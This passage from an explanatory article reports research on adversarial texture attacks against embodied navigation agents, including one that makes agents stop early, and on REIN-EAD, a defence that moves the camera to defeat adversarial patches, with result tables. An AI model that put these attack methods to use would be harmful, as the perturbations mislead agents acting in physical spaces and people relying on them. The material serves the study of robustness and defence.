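The attack estimates how much each of the agent's recent views contributed to its answer. It then changes the surface textures of objects visible in the three most influential views, by at most 32 grey levels per pixel in the rendered image. For the chessboard question, these objects may include a sofa and a laptop, because the agent infers the room from the furniture. The altered textures stay fixed over time, despite the word "spatiotemporal" in the title.

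The researchers optimised the textures against an agent called PACMAN and reused them on three variants. The table gives the share of correct answers when the agent started 30 steps from its target. It includes MeshAdv, an attack designed for static scenes, for comparison.

| Agent | No attack | MeshAdv | Spatiotemporal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN | 44.2% | 15.3% | 4.3% |
| NAV-GRU, a different memory | 43.7% | 17.0% | 6.2% |
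| NAV-React, no memory | 43.7% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| VIS-VGG, a different visual network | 45.8% | 15.2% | 4.8% |

Choosing objects from the agent's history made the attack stronger than MeshAdv. But NAV-React, which has no memory, failed just as badly, so the attack does not depend on corrupting a memory. The history is mainly useful for choosing which objects to change.

A second version of the attack was designed to make the agents stop too early. When they started 50 steps from the target, it reduced PACMAN's net progress towards the target from 1.86 to 0.10 in the simulator's units of distance, and NAV-React's from 1.51 to just below zero.

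Changing the agent's path barely weakened the attack. When the researchers kept the altered textures but started the agent elsewhere in the house, 10 steps from the target, its accuracy was 8.2%, compared with 6.1% from the original starting point and 51.4% without an attack. The textures also worked, though less well, in a second renderer that the researchers had not used in the attack.

Training PACMAN on attacked scenes raised its accuracy from 5.7% to 23.6% under a new attack made specifically against the retrained agent. Training on random noise raised it only to 8.5%.

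### Moving to get a better view

If an agent can choose where to look, it can also use that freedom to defend itself. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), describes REIN-EAD, a system that moves its camera to gather views in which an adversarial patch is less convincing. One network combines each new view with what it has already seen and makes a prediction. A second, much smaller network chooses the next camera movement. It learns by PPO, with a reward at each step of

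r_t = L_(t−1) − γ L_t

where L is the prediction error and γ, at most 1, gives later steps less weight. Adding up the rewards with those weights cancels all the intermediate errors and leaves L₀ − γ^H L_H after H steps. The agent therefore gets feedback at every step but gains nothing in total from a view that helps only briefly.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on face recognition and scanned 3D objects. The table gives success rates for attacks designed to work from several viewpoints, then for the strongest defence-aware attacks they tried.

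| Attacker's goal | No defence | REIN-EAD | REIN-EAD, defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass as another person | 89.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Avoid being recognised | 98.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Make an object look like another | 96.2% | 4.3% | 29.0% |

Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 89% in both tasks. For objects, the defence-aware result was much worse than the ordinary one, but still better than the best fixed-view defence's 45.1%. Movement alone did not provide this protection. The multi-view attack on faces still succeeded 76.8% of the time when a conventional recogniser combined views from random camera movements.

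Yang and colleagues also used CARLA, but to test vehicle detection rather than driving. In one attack, patches covering a quarter of a vehicle's front view lowered an ordinary detector's average precision from 81.0% to 28.5%. REIN-EAD scored 82.8% under the same attack. The CARLA results include no attack designed against REIN-EAD.

The main drawback is the time required. In the face tests, the system took up to 16 steps, and the perception network accounted for 98.4% of the computation, so each extra view takes almost as much computation as the first. Even if the network kept up with a camera taking 20 images a second, 16 views would take 0.8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel 11 metres in that time, and it could not freely circle a suspicious object. A drone can move sideways more freely, but a person holding a printed pattern can keep turning it towards the drone.
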